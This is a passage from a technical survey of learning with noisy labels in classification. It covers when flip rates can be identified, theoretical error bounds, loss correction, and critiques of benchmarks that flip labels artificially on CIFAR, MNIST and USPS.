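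Label-Aware Noise Elimination (*LANE*; Sosea and Caragea, 2026) reduces the influence of suspicious labels without replacing them. It starts with the Area Under the Margin but adjusts negative margins for how similar the given class is to the one the network scores highest. In one of the paper's examples, the given label, "fear", scores 1.2 and another emotion scores highest at 1.8, so the ordinary margin is −0.6. The adjusted margin is −0.67 if the other emotion is "anger", which is close to fear, and −1.15 if it is "trust".

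The method averages each example's margin over training, then takes the mean of the negative averages. Examples above that mean keep their full weight. The weight of examples below it falls along a Gaussian curve, to 61% at one standard deviation below the mean and 14% at two. Because the cut-off is a mean, some examples will usually lose weight even if every label is correct.

On ten text data sets with their original labels, Sosea and Caragea report an average gain of 2.88 points over the Area Under the Margin method, using about 1.8 times as much computation as standard training. When they replaced the adjusted margins with ordinary ones, the score on a set of emotional dialogues fell from 60.8 to 58.7, so class similarity seems to matter.

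The similarity adjustment is lenient towards confusions between neighbouring classes, even though margin-dependent models predict that wrong labels are most common there. This can still be sensible, because if fewer than half the labels at an input are wrong, keeping them all leaves the Bayes classifier unchanged, while overwriting them with a poor prediction can move the boundary. *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also leaves labels in place. It adds a term to the loss based on the margin between the given label and its competitors, with a threshold calibrated from the data, so it needs neither known flip rates nor clean labels.

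## What noisy labels alone cannot reveal

Ordinary logistic regression treats labels as uncertain by nature. An input x is positive with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)), and nobody mislabels anything. Du and Cai point out that a very different process produces the same data. Suppose a hyperplane separates the classes perfectly, so that the clean label is positive exactly where w·x ≥ 0, and annotators flip it with probability

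ρ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(|w·x|)).

On the positive side of the boundary, the noisy label is positive unless an annotator flips it, so it is positive with probability 1 − 1/(1 + exp(w·x)) = 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)). On the negative side, it is positive only if an annotator flips it, again with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)). Every input therefore has the same noisy class probability whether the randomness comes from annotators' mistakes or from natural ambiguity, so we cannot distinguish the two using one noisy label per input, however many inputs are labeled.

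The logistic curve is not special here. If flips do not depend on the class and stay below one half, rearranging the formula for η̄ gives

η(x) = ½ + (η̄(x) − ½)/(1 − 2ρ(x)).

This is a valid probability for any ρ(x) between 0 and the smaller of η̄(x) and 1 − η̄(x). If 80% of the noisy labels at an input are positive, the flip probability could be anything from 0 to 0.2, and η(x) could be anything from 0.8 to 1.

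### Who needs to know the difference

Finding the decision boundary doesn't require knowing which of these explanations is correct, because they all put η(x) on the same side of one half. But the difference matters to a surgeon who operates only when the probability of disease exceeds 90%. If η̄ = 0.8 for some patient, the true probability may be above or below that threshold.

The same uncertainty affects anyone who judges annotators or pays for better ones. In the running example, better annotators would remove the 5% error if it comes from mistakes, but would change nothing if it comes from ambiguity.

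### Two unknown numbers are already too many

Class-conditional noise has only two unknown rates for the whole data set, but single noisy labels do not determine even those. The clean class probability is

η(x) = (η̄(x) − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

which is valid whenever ρ₋ is no larger than the lowest η̄ in the data and ρ₊ is no larger than 1 minus the highest. If η̄ runs from 0.2 to 0.9, ρ₋ can be anything up to 0.2 and ρ₊ anything up to 0.1. The clean boundary lies where η̄ = ½ + (ρ₋ − ρ₊)/2, so the correct cut-off could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.6. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by mixing a few inputs of one class into the other. The altered classes, combined with different noise rates, produce exactly the same data.

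The usual remedy is to assume that each class has anchor points, which are inputs whose clean label is certain. The lowest η̄ then equals ρ₋ and the highest equals 1 − ρ₊, so the cut-off in the example is 0.55. But we cannot confirm from noisy labels that anchor points exist.

*Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) considers a learner that knows how common each class is. If the two classes are equally common, the learner can find the cut-off it needs, ½ + (ρ₋ − ρ₊)/2, because it equals the share of noisy labels that are positive. If the classes are unequal, knowing their proportions is generally not enough. For example, if 20% of clean labels and 28% of noisy labels are positive, the noise rates could be ρ₊ = 0 and ρ₋ = 0.1, which give a cut-off of 0.55, or ρ₊ = 0.2 and ρ₋ = 0.15, which give 0.475.

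### An error that more data cannot remove

Im and Grigas asked what a learner can guarantee if it knows only that ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) never exceeds some r below 1. Their proof uses three inputs. One is certainly positive and one certainly negative, so both classes have anchor points. The third, b, is ambiguous, and with r = 0.4 its labels could come from either of these situations:

| At input b | Situation A | Situation B |
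|---|---|---|
| Clean class probability | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Share of positive labels flipped | 20% | 0% |
| Share of negative labels flipped | 0% | 20% |
| Noisy class probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best prediction at b is positive in situation A and negative in situation B, but the noisy labels look the same in both. A learner can therefore only guess at b, and a wrong guess raises the probability of error there by 0.25. In general, they prove that however many examples a learner gets, its worst-case expected excess error is at least r/16, which is 2.5 percentage points here.

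Their upper bound for a learner that ignores the noise is 3r, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the data grow. Since both bounds are proportional to r, they conclude that ignoring the noise is optimal when no further assumptions are made. But the constants differ by a factor of 48, and the upper bound is uninformative once r reaches one third. In their abstract, they describe the lower bound as proportional to the average noise rate, but r is an upper limit on the sum of the two noise rates at every input.

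Im and Grigas also state that the r/16 lower bound on excess error holds when a margin condition limits how many inputs have η(x) near one half. This cannot be right for small r if the constants in the condition are fixed. With r = 0.05, noise can change the better prediction only where η(x) is between about 0.47 and 0.53. If at most 2.6% of inputs fall in that range, a flexible learner that ignores the noise has an excess error of at most 0.14 percentage points, which is less than r/16 = 0.31. Class-dependent flips therefore also do limited damage when few inputs are ambiguous.

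The lower bound does not contradict the consistency theorem of Menon and colleagues, who assume that the two flip rates are equal at each input and below one half. Under that assumption, η̄(b) = ½ would imply η(b) = ½, so both predictions would be equally good. The table shows what can be learned from unlimited noisy labels, one per input, under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Boundary | Clean class probabilities |
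|---|---|---|
| Equal flip rates at each input, below ½ | Yes | No |
| Deterministic clean labels, both rates below ½ | Yes | Yes, since all are 0 or 1 |
| Constant rate for each class, with anchor points | Yes | Yes |
| Constant rate for each class, without anchor points | Generally not | No |
| Boundary-consistent noise with unequal rates | Only the order of inputs | No |
| Only ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) ≤ r | No | No |

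### Relative signal strength

An upper bound on the flip rates is a crude measure of difficulty. For example, uniform 40% noise has r = 0.8 but does not move the decision boundary. Zhu and colleagues' relative signal strength measures the damage at each input. For two classes, it compares η̄(x) − ½ with η(x) − ½.

With more than two classes, the ratio for each class j is the gap between the highest noisy class probability and the noisy probability of class j, divided by the same gap for the clean probabilities. The signal strength is the smallest of these ratios. If the clean probabilities are (0, 1, 0) and the noisy ones are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the signal strength is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.3.

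Overall similarity between the clean and noisy probabilities is a poor substitute for signal strength. If the clean probabilities are (0.05, 0.7, 0.25), noisy probabilities of (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) are more than ten times closer to them than (0.25, 0.7, 0.05) under the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the closer set has a slightly lower signal strength, 0.67 against 0.69, because its leading class has a smaller lead over the runner-up.

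Suppose the strength exceeds κ on all but a share ε of inputs. For K classes and n examples, and up to constants and logarithms in the terms with n, Zhu and colleagues prove that

- no learner can guarantee an expected excess error below ((K − 1)/K)·ε + 1/(κ√n);
- a learner that ignores the noise achieves ε + √(V/n)/κ, where V measures the complexity of the model class.

The upper bound requires the model class to contain the Bayes classifier for the noisy labels. With two classes and ε = 4%, the error that no amount of noisy data can remove is between 2 and 4 percentage points. The bounds differ because the lower bound lets the learner know which inputs have a weak signal, so it can guess on those inputs and be right half the time, whereas a learner that ignores the noise may be wrong on all of them.

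The theorem also covers noise whose signal fades gradually. If the share of inputs with signal strength at most κ is at most C·κ^α + ε, the theorem bounds the excess error above ε at a rate of n^(−α/(2+2α)). The running example has α = 1 and ε = 0, which gives n^(−1/4). The actual clean excess error falls faster, as n^(−1/3), so the bound is somewhat loose for noise of this shape.

If the clean labels are deterministic, noise leaves the Bayes classifier unchanged exactly when the correct label is still the most likely one at every input. This condition allows more noise when there are more classes, and with ten classes almost 90% of labels could be wrong. To guarantee that the classifier is also unchanged for ambiguous inputs, all wrong labels must be equally likely, and human annotators violate that condition. Suppose an image has probabilities of 0.45 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.15 for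 deer. If annotators label 20% of cats as dogs and make no other mistakes, the noisy probabilities are 0.36, 0.49 and 0.15, so the Bayes classifier's prediction changes from cat to dog.

The method of ignoring the noise and training a linear classifier on pretrained features worked with three different feature extractors on CIFAR images. Accuracy stayed almost flat as the noise increased, and its level depended on the quality of the features. A linear classifier on raw pixels was just as stable but much less accurate. Tuning used cross-validation on the noisy labels, so the method needed no clean data. It fell short only on the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, where it scored 95.7% and the specialised method ProMix scored 96.3%.

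### Known ceilings on the flip rates

*Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* assumes that the learner knows an upper bound on each flip rate. The correct cut-off for η̄(x) must then lie between (1 − ρ₊max)/2 and (1 + ρ₋max)/2. The Bayes classifier predicts negative below that range and positive above it. For a screening programme that misses at most 40% of tumours and raises false alarms for at most 10% of healthy patients, the Bayes prediction is certain where η̄ is below 0.3 or above 0.55.

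Between those values, the ceilings don't determine which label is more likely to be correct. Under margin-dependent noise, the inputs left undecided are those nearest the boundary. With ceilings of one half, the range in the running example is 0.25 to 0.75, which covers every input within 0.07 of the boundary. Cheng and colleagues therefore ask an expert to label a few of the undecided inputs, and give those examples more weight to make up for their small number.

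The test used a small image data set with random flip functions unrelated to the boundary. With both ceilings at 0.4, training on all the noisy labels gave 74.7% accuracy, and training only on the examples whose labels were certain gave 71.9%. Adding 20 expert labels to those examples raised accuracy to 78.3%, while adding the same 20 to the full noisy set raised it only to 75.0%.

If the ceilings are unknown, Cheng and colleagues use the limits ρ₊(x) ≤ 1 − η̄(x) and ρ₋(x) ≤ η̄(x). These are too loose to certify any label, so they average the limits over the ten nearest neighbours. An input then counts as certainly negative if its η̄ is less than half its neighbours' average. This worked about as well in their tests as using known ceilings, but the rule depends more on how fast η̄ changes than on how often labels flip.

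All these methods also need a good estimate of η̄. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, warn that neural networks are often overconfident. A network that has memorised its labels estimates η̄ to be near 0 or 1 everywhere, which would make every label look certain.

### Confidence scores and repeated labels

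A confidence score gives the probability that a particular label is correct, so it directly distinguishes mistakes from ambiguity. Suppose again that 80% of labels at an input are positive. If the input is ambiguous and annotators make no mistakes, every label has a score of 1, including the negative ones. If the input is certainly positive, the positive labels have a score of 1 and the negative ones a score of 0. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (Berthon et al., 2021) uses such scores to approximate the flip probabilities at each input, and then corrects the training loss. But if the scores come from annotators, those who confidently apply the wrong standard will report high confidence in their errors.

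Repeated labels are another way to separate the two. If annotators label the same item independently and flip both classes at the same rate, two of them disagree with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ). Disagreement on 32% of items implies ρ = 0.2, and perfect agreement implies no flips. If the rates differ by class, there are three unknowns (η, ρ₊ and ρ₋), and two labels per item are too few. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) gives 2C − 1 as the number of labels per item required in general for C classes. Ten classes require 19, so the 51 labels per image in CIFAR-10H are enough, but the three in CIFAR-10N are not.

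Since most data sets have one label per item, the same paper also uses the labels of each item's nearest neighbours. This works only if the neighbours share a clean label. Where the clean labels are ambiguous, they can differ between neighbours, and three neighbours with η = 0.8 and no flips produce the same distribution of labels as three with η = 1 and ρ = 0.2. Even repeated labels for the same item cannot reveal a misconception that all annotators share.

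### A small clean sample

Hospitals often have many labels that software extracted from reports and a few that experts have checked. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* combines the two. Its method estimates η̄(x) from the large noisy set and the flip rates from the checked examples, which have both noisy and clean labels. Together these estimates determine the cut-off. The method assigns a label only where η̄(x) is farther from the cut-off than a safety margin, which has to be large enough to allow for estimation errors. For the remaining inputs, it either uses expert labels or draws a random label from the estimated clean class probability, redrawn in every pass through the data.

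Constant flip rates can be estimated from few checked examples. With 100 checked positives and ρ₊ = 0.2, the standard error is 4 percentage points, and an error of that size moves the cut-off by 2 points. Rates that vary with the input are much harder to estimate. The paper's bound on the squared error for neural networks falls as n₀^(−2p/((2p+k)(d+1))), where n₀ is the number of checked examples, d the number of features, p the smoothness of the functions and k their intrinsic complexity. For d = 10 and p = k = 2, the exponent is about −0.06, so reducing the bound to a tenth would take over 10¹⁶ times as many checked examples.

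In a simulation with 100 features and input-dependent flips, a classifier trained on 5,000 noisy examples had a clean excess error of 7.9 points. With 1,000 checked examples, the error fell only to 7.5 points in the version with random labels, but to 2.3 in the version with expert labels. With 2,000, the random-label version reached 2.8 points, little better than the 3.0 from training on the checked examples alone.

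The paper also reports results on 26,684 chest X-rays, where 12.6% of the software's pneumonia labels were wrong. The F₁ score in the table combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

| Training data | AUROC | F₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels only, 10% of images | 0.815 | 0.504 |
| Noisy labels only, 70% of images | 0.863 | 0.373 |
| Both, random labels near the cut-off | 0.860 | 0.565 |
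| Both, expert labels near the cut-off | 0.867 | 0.572 |
| The large set with all labels corrected | 0.870 | 0.574 |

A classifier trained on the noisy labels alone ranked patients almost as well as one trained on fully corrected labels, but its F₁ score was very low. Clean data greatly improved F₁ but barely improved the ranking. This suggests that the noise had mainly moved the cut-off, and that a few checked labels could correct much of the error by moving it back.

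### Correcting the loss with one flip rate per input

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) developed loss correction for neural networks with a known table of flip rates between classes. *Resurfacing the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction* (Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand, 2026) applies it to two-class problems where the flip rate depends on the input but not on the class, so each input needs only one flip rate.

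Let ℓ(f, y) be the ordinary loss of prediction f for label y, and −y the opposite label. The average of the corrected loss ℓ̃ over the flips must equal the clean loss, so

(1 − ρ)·ℓ̃(f, y) + ρ·ℓ̃(f, −y) = ℓ(f, y)

for both values of y. Solving the two equations gives

ℓ̃(f, y) = [(1 − ρ)·ℓ(f, y) − ρ·ℓ(f, −y)]/(1 − 2ρ).

For example, suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to the positive label for a positive input. Its logistic loss is 0.105 if the observed label is positive and 2.303 if it is negative. If the label flips with probability ρ = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.627 and 3.035. The expected corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, which equals the clean loss.

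A flexible learner with unlimited data can find the boundary without this correction, but needs it to estimate η(x) instead of η̄(x). The correction also helps limited models. In the earlier example with three groups and a single cut, a 40% flip rate in the left group led the learner to a rule with 45% clean error. The corrected loss restores that group's full weight, and the learner chooses the rule with 10% error.

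The correction has a drawback near the boundary, where the least reliable labels get the largest corrections. It multiplies the difference between the losses for the two labels by 1/(1 − 2ρ), which is 10 at ρ = 0.45 and 50 at ρ = 0.49. The corrected logistic loss also has no lower limit, so a network that memorises its labels can keep reducing it by becoming more confident in them, whether they are right or wrong.

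If the learner uses an estimate ρ̂ instead of the true rate, a flexible model trained with the logistic loss converges to

½ + (η(x) − ½)·(1 − 2ρ(x))/(1 − 2ρ̂(x)),

as long as this is between 0 and 1. An error in ρ̂ therefore leaves the boundary in place if ρ̂ is below one half, but it distorts the probabilities. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.2, the model's probability is 0.725 for ρ̂ = 0.1 and 0.95 for ρ̂ = 0.3. For ρ̂ = 0.35 the formula gives 1.1, which means that the loss has no minimum and training pushes the prediction towards certainty. Limited models can tolerate large underestimates. In the example with three groups, any estimate between 5% and 40% for the left group leads to the better rule.

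Aydın and colleagues offer several ways to estimate the rates that take little computation, and report good results on images, audio and tabular data with both neural networks and boosted decision trees. *Improving the Instance-Dependent Transition Matrix Estimation by Exploiting Self-Supervised Learning* (Lin, 2025) reduces the estimation error with features learned without labels. But an estimate based on one noisy label per example always needs a further assumption, because every rate up to the smaller of η̄(x) and 1 − η̄(x) fits the data equally well. Choosing the largest of these rates amounts to assuming that clean labels are deterministic. The corrected loss then trains the model to predict the majority label with certainty, as if the learner had replaced every minority label with the majority one.

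## Experiments with artificially flipped labels

Nobody knows the true flip probabilities in a real data set, so researchers often create the noise themselves. They take trusted labels, flip some of them by a chosen rule, train a classifier on the noisy labels and test it on clean ones. This way they know which training labels are wrong and can change the noise without changing the inputs. But several popular rules do not concentrate the flips near the decision boundary, so a good result under them is weak evidence that a classifier can handle margin-dependent noise.

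### Rules for choosing which labels to flip

The designer of an artificial dataset knows the boundary and can use distance from it in a formula. Researchers have no such formula for photographs, so they use substitutes.

Many results on "instance-dependent" noise use a rule based on random projections. The rule draws a flip rate for each image from a bell curve around the desired average, typically with a standard deviation of 0.1. It then multiplies the pixel values by random weights to score each wrong class, and these scores determine which wrong label the image is likely to receive. The image therefore affects which wrong label it gets but not its chance of getting one. With an average rate of 40%, about 16% of images have a flip rate above one half, and clear images are as likely to be among them as blurry ones.

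Other researchers train a network on the clean labels and flip a label more often where the network's two highest class probabilities are close. This concentrates the flips near the network's own decision boundary, which may differ from the true one. Another option is to have several imperfect models label the data and pick one model's label at random for each input, so the wrong labels fall wherever the models make mistakes.

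### Tests with a known linear boundary

Du and Cai drew points at random from a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and used the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 as the true boundary. They flipped labels according to symmetric and asymmetric versions of their Gaussian and Laplace curves, with λ = 0.3 for the asymmetric versions. They then trained symmetric and asymmetric versions of four models (Gaussian-noise, Laplace-noise, logistic and probit) on 200 to 3,000 noisy examples. They tested each model on 10,000 clean examples and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

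If w = (1, 1), as the equation of the line suggests, 28% of labels are wrong under symmetric Laplace noise and 32% under symmetric Gaussian noise. Even so, the accuracies they plot for these two cases lie between about 91% and 99%. They report that, across these tests and others on public data sets, the asymmetric models did better overall than standard linear models, and the asymmetric Laplace model did best. The artificial tests favour the new models because the noise comes from the same formulas those models fit.

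In the 16-input simulation by Menon and colleagues, η is one half at the one very noisy input, so the label there is a coin toss with or without flips. The noisy labels therefore have exactly the same distribution as under uniform noise at the rate used for the other 15 inputs. The ranking excess also shrank as the sample grew, but this confirms the theory only for uniform noise.

Another simulation used 5,000 points drawn from two Gaussian clouds to test whether the Isotron, which learns a direction and a rising probability curve together, could recover η̄. Its estimate closely matched the true curve, but the flips were confined to such a narrow strip that they affected only about 2% of labels.

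The 2016 preprint *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* includes a harder version of the experiment, in which about 16% of labels are wrong. The clean labels are deterministic, and each is flipped with probability 1/(1 + exp(|z|)), where z is the score. The Isotron reached 99.46% accuracy on the clean labels. However, as Du and Cai showed, such data are indistinguishable from ordinary logistic regression data, so logistic regression would have been just as suitable.

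### The digit experiments

Menon and colleagues also tested the Isotron on distinguishing handwritten digits, 0 from 9 in the USPS collection and 6 from 7 in MNIST. They fitted a hyperplane w to the clean labels by least squares, then flipped training labels with a probability that depended on ⟨w, x⟩. The table gives the average accuracy on clean USPS test labels over 25 rounds of flipping. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

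| α | Ridge regression | Logistic regression | Isotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 87.6% | 97.3% |
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 70.1% | 72.4% |

On MNIST, the Isotron still scored 99% at α = 0.5, while the other two methods scored 94%. Part of the gap may come from the other methods' penalty, which was only 10⁻⁸ and so did little to stop them from fitting wrong labels.

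The larger problem is the flip rule, which according to the text imitates an annotator who makes mistakes on easily confused digits. The printed formula is α·σ(⟨w, x⟩²), where σ is the sigmoid, which equals one half at zero and approaches 1 for large values. With α = 0.3, the flip probability is 15% on the boundary, 22% where ⟨w, x⟩ = 1 and almost 30% where ⟨w, x⟩ = 2. Flips therefore become more likely farther from the boundary, the opposite of what the text describes. This rule would also violate the Isotron's assumptions, because the probability of a positive noisy label would fall with distance on the positive side.

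The 2016 preprint uses a different flip probability, 1/(1 + exp(α·|⟨w, x⟩|)), which does fall with distance from the boundary. Under this formula, a larger α should mean fewer flips, but the reported share of wrong USPS labels rises from 0.03% at α = 1/8 to 43.8% at α = 8. The preprint also removes images close to the boundary to make the classes separable, and it compares the Isotron only with ridge regression.

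The numbers make sense if the program divided by α instead of multiplying by it. Each reported share then implies a typical distance from the boundary, and the four largest values of α all imply a distance of about 2.0. This is an inference from the table, but the agreement is hard to explain otherwise. On this reading, the USPS results are:

| α | Flip probability at distance 2 (50% at the boundary) | Wrong labels | Ridge regression | Isotron |
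|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 11.8% | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 27% | 26.6% | 89.9% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 38% | 37.7% | 74.1% | 78.6% |
| 8 | 44% | 43.8% | 61.9% | 64.7% |

The Isotron does better than ridge regression where the noise is heavy and nearly uniform. At α = 1, where flips are much more common near the boundary than elsewhere, ridge regression is ahead by 1.5 points. On MNIST, the two methods are almost level at α = 1, and the Isotron is ahead by 12 points at α = 8.

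The preprint does not establish which rule produced the 2018 table, but it allows a rough check. If noise affects ridge regression in about the same way in both versions, the 2018 ridge scores at α = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 correspond to roughly 22%, 32% and 39% wrong labels. Each of these rates is more than 70% of α, which Menon and colleagues describe as the maximum flip rate. When the average flip rate is that close to the maximum, the noise must be spread over most of the images. The 2018 table therefore suggests that the Isotron performs well under heavy, widespread noise on two easy pairs of digits, but it is not evidence about noise concentrated at the boundary.

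They also ran the Isotron on 12 public data sets without adding any noise, and it beat both other methods on nine. They took this as confirmation that boundary-consistent noise describes real labelling, but the result can't show that without clean labels, because a more flexible curve could help for many reasons. The comparison methods also did suspiciously badly. On German credit data, ridge regression scored 66%, while always predicting the more common class would score 70%.

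### Flips that follow a network's confidence

Zhang and colleagues tested Progressive Label Correction, which overwrites labels that a network confidently contradicts, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They first trained a network on the original labels and treated its class probabilities as the true ones. They then drew new "clean" labels from these probabilities, which makes the network the Bayes classifier by construction. Every flip replaced the most likely class with the second most likely. If g is the gap between those two probabilities, the three flip rules are:

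- Type I: ½ − ½g²
- Type II: 1 − g³
- Type III: 1 − (g³ + g² + g)/3

The flip rates are 48%, 99% and 92% at g = 0.2, and 10%, 27% and 19% at g = 0.9. Zhang and colleagues then multiplied the rates by a constant to make 35% or 70% of all labels wrong.

They present these rules as polynomial-margin diminishing noise, but none strictly meets the definition, which requires flips to become rarer than natural exceptions as η(x) approaches 1. For two classes, the Type I rule equals 2η(1 − η), so flips remain about twice as common as exceptions. Flips approach six times the rate of exceptions under Type II and four times under Type III. On a finite data set, the rules can still satisfy the definition if c₁ is large enough, but the bound then restricts very little.

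The table shows test accuracies for Type I noise, averaged over three runs. In the last row, Zhang and colleagues added 60% uniform noise to the 35% Type I noise, so about 70% of labels are wrong.

| Noise | CIFAR-10, standard training | CIFAR-10, Progressive Label Correction | CIFAR-100, standard training | CIFAR-100, Progressive Label Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, 35% | 78.1% | 82.8% | 57.7% | 60.0% |
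| Type I, 70% | 42.0% | 42.7% | 39.3% | 45.9% |
| Type I, 35%, plus 60% uniform | 64.3% | 72.2% | 36.0% | 51.7% |

On CIFAR-10, label correction gains almost five points at 35% noise and almost nothing at 70%, where results varied by about two points between runs. The gain nearly disappears because, at 70% noise, at least 40% of inputs must have a flip rate above one half. To see this, let a be the share of such inputs. Their flip rate is at most 1, and the rate of all other inputs is at most ½, so the average is at most a + (1 − a)/2, which reaches 70% only if a is at least 40%.

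Every flip of an input's label gives the same wrong class, so that class is the most common noisy label for at least 40% of inputs. A learner that always predicts the most common noisy label is therefore right about the clean label for at most 60% of inputs. Label correction cannot detect that the majority label is wrong. It still gains over six points on CIFAR-100 at 70% noise, which is possible because there is room to improve on the remaining inputs.

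With a similar number of wrong labels, standard training on CIFAR-10 scores 22 points higher when most of the noise is uniform. Uniform noise spreads the wrong labels over nine classes, so the correct label can still be the most common even when 70% of labels are wrong.

### The same amount of noise in different places

Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, held the amount of noise fixed and varied where it fell. They first considered noise that does not depend on the input. If all wrong classes are equally likely, the noise leaves the best classifier for c classes unchanged until the share of wrong labels reaches (c − 1)/c, or 99.9% for a thousand classes. If labels can flip to only s other classes, the threshold is s/(s + 1), which is 50% when s = 1, however many classes there are.

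They then argue that the most harmful flips are those farthest from the boundary, where the true class is much more likely than any other class. Flips there can create a new boundary in the middle of a class. Their warning in the abstract about noise that "targets decision boundaries" can give the opposite impression.

A calculation for two classes makes the claim more precise. Suppose the noise flips only labels of the more likely class.

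| Probability of the likelier class | Share of its labels that must flip to change the best prediction | Share of all labels at the input | Loss of accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 9% | 5% | 10 points |
| 0.95 | 47% | 45% | 90 points |

For an ideal learner, changing a prediction far from the boundary causes a larger loss than changing one near it, but also takes more flips. In both cases the loss is twice the share of labels flipped, so distance alone does not make a flip more harmful. Once the prediction at an input has changed, however, further flips there do no additional damage. Noise concentrated near the boundary soon reaches this point, whereas inputs far from the boundary can take many more flips before further ones stop doing harm.

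To test the effect of placement, Oyen and colleagues drew data from two-dimensional Gaussian clouds, with up to ten classes and 100 training examples per class. Some classes overlapped and others were far apart. They used five rules:

| Rule | Labels most likely to flip | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-x | All equally likely | More often a class that is plausible at that input |
| Resampling | Where the true class has a low probability | More often a plausible class |
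| Inverse resampling | Where the true class has a high probability | More often a plausible class |
| GapMin | Nearest the boundary | The closest competitor |
| GapMax | Farthest from the boundary | The closest competitor |

They trained a network with two hidden layers of ten units, from five random starts, at noise levels from 0 to 100%. GapMax noise reduced accuracy significantly even at 10% and 20%. Results under uniform-x noise were statistically indistinguishable from those under class-conditional noise, so the effect on accuracy depended on where labels flipped, not only on which wrong labels they became.

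Two standard remedies, CleanLab and Co-Teaching, helped little. CleanLab removes examples that are probably mislabelled, and Co-Teaching trains two networks that select training examples for each other. With ten classes, both improved accuracy at 10% noise, but at higher noise levels CleanLab made little difference and Co-Teaching did worse than standard training.

On CIFAR images, Oyen and colleagues used only the GapMax rule, so they did not test noise near the boundary. To measure distance, they compared each image's hash, a short numerical summary that is similar for pictures that look alike, with the average hash of each class. The table shows the accuracy of standard training on CIFAR-10.

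| Noise | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional, one wrong class | 78.2% | 58.9% | 35.3% |
| GapMax, one wrong class | 76.9% | 59.9% | 35.9% |
| Class-conditional, five wrong classes | 80.8% | 66.9% | 48.7% |
| GapMax, five wrong classes | 78.7% | 63.7% | 40.7% |

With one wrong class, the placement of the flipped labels hardly affects accuracy, but with five, GapMax lowers it by two to eight points. On CIFAR-100, GapMax lowers accuracy by about three to eleven points across the same settings. The effect may be smaller than on the artificial data because the hash measures visual similarity, so an image far from the boundary by this measure may be close to the boundary that the network learns.

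Remedies for label noise can lower accuracy when most labels in a class are wrong, because a method that relies on the majority label discards the correct ones. With class-conditional noise that flipped labels to a single wrong class, CleanLab's accuracy fell from 83.4% at 40% noise to 21.7% at 60%, well below that of standard training.

### Wrong labels from corrupted images

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, published in June 2026, instead makes the inputs harder to classify and uses models' predictions, some of them wrong, as labels. For CIFAR-10, the benchmark applies one of 15 corruptions, such as blur, fog or loss of contrast, at three levels of severity. Four different neural networks then classify each corrupted image, and one network's prediction, chosen at random, becomes the training label. Similar procedures for MNIST and for Adult, a table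 of census records, bring the total to 90 settings. In CIFAR-10, the share of wrong labels ranges from 8% to 75%.

To measure instance dependence, the benchmark's designers compare each input's label probabilities with the average for its class. The mean squared difference would be zero under class-conditional noise, but it was positive in every setting. Like the cluster test on CIFAR-10N, this measure detects instance dependence but not margin dependence.

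The wrong label an image tends to get depends on the type of corruption. Severe pixel noise causes many kinds of CIFAR-10 image to be labelled "frog", and blur causes them to be labelled "cat". On MNIST, rotated digits tend to be labelled 2. Errors that favour one class in this way differ from ordinary confusion between neighbouring classes.

The table compares the new benchmark with an older one, PL-IDN, in which imperfect models label uncorrupted images. Distance from human labels is the total variation distance from CIFAR-10H, which ranges from 0 (identical label probabilities) to 1. The learners trained on the uncorrupted images with the noisy labels. DivideMix, the last method, treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabelled.

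| Source of noise | Wrong labels | Distance from human labels | Standard training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN, low | 10.8% | 0.180 | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 0.133 | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| PL-IDN, medium | 19.4% | 0.301 | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| Moderate snow | 19.4% | 0.227 | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |

At these noise levels, the two benchmarks give similar accuracies. At higher levels, the designers report failures of Co-Teaching and DivideMix that do not occur with a comparable amount of PL-IDN noise. They conclude that the structure of noise matters as well as its rate, which fits the results of Oyen and colleagues. However, DivideMix was already 10 to 15 points behind standard training at low and medium noise on both benchmarks, so its failures at higher noise may partly reflect how it was set up.

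When corruption is mild, it also explains fewer of the wrong labels than the design suggests. An optional "clean-start" version keeps only images that all four networks classify correctly before corruption. With mild frost, this reduces the share of wrong labels from 10.1% to 2.8%. Therefore, at least 72% of the wrong labels in the standard version are on images that one or more networks misclassified before corruption.

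The new labels are closer to human labels than PL-IDN's are at every noise level tested. But only about 5% of the individual judgments in CIFAR-10H are wrong, so a benchmark with 48% wrong labels can't be very realistic by this measure.

### When the noise generator resembles the learner

A test with artificially flipped labels can show how a method performs under a given flipping rule, but not how often annotators' mistakes follow that rule. The results can be especially misleading when the rule comes from a model similar to the one being trained.

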